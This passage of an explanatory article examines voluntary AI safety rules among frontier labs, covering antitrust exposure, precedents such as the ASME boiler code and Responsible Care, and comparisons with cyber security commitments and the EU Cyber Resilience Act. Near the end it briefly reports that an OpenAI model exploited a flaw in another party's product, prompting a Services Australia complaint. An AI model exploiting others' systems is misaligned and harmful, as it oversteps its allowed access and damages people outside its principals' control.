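The labs could not defend themselves against an antitrust suit simply by saying they were protecting the public. The National Society of Professional Engineers tried that defence after it banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous, and the Supreme Court rejected it in 1978. Another precedent could apply to the Standards Authority. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards body's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court ruled that they could be liable. Developers of open-weight models might sue on similar grounds if the Authority's standards shut them out. FINRA has some protection from such suits because the SEC supervises it, so the labs may have lost legal protection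 as well as authority when they lost federal oversight.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver for talks on safety, while Altman has said that the work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance has a useful precedent in cyber security, where the two federal antitrust agencies announced in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Similar guidance could cover incident reports and testing methods fairly easily, but it would be much harder to write for a cap on capability, because a cap deliberately keeps a better product off the market.

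### Why voluntary rules might still be worth having

Companies can write rules much faster than legislatures. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Act's duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025. The first seven companies made their White House commitments less than eight months after ChatGPT's launch.

Company rules can also give lawmakers something tested to copy. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to what its models could do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own versions, and the Seoul commitments spread the idea to other companies. California's SB 53 then required large developers to publish such a framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for violations that include breaking their own rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a framework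 from developers of the most advanced models. Without the company policies to draw on, legislators writing rules in 2023 would probably have produced worse ones.

Mechanical engineers did something similar a century earlier. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a boiler code in 1915, when steam boilers were killing people across the United States. States adopted the code into law, and boilers became much safer. The comparison with AI companies is limited, because the engineers who wrote the code were not all competing to be the first to sell the largest boiler.

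The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a less encouraging example. American chemical companies adopted it after gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. In its early years it had no outside inspectors and no real penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies and found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly. It suggested that companies with poor records may have joined to benefit from the programme's reputation. The industry later required outside certification.

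Voluntary schemes also risk giving politicians a reason to do nothing. The September pact could become a draft for a law, as its signatories suggested, or politicians could cite it to argue that no law is needed. SB 53's penalties are also small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, although a court finding that a lab had broken its own safety rules might hurt the lab more than the fine.

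### How the incentives differ from those in cyber security

Companies that signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord mostly promised to protect their own customers, who could switch to a competitor if a company broke its promise. AI labs' promises often protect people who are not their customers and who may never know that delaying a model spared them harm. Services Australia's complaint was not about a product it had bought from OpenAI, so it could not punish the company by cancelling a subscription.

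The Tech Accord's most easily checked pledge was that every member would have a policy for receiving reports of flaws. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make such a policy a legal requirement for makers of digital products from December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, the Act has also required them to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. This duty falls on the maker of the flawed product, so it would not have required OpenAI to report that its model had exploited a flaw in someone else's product.
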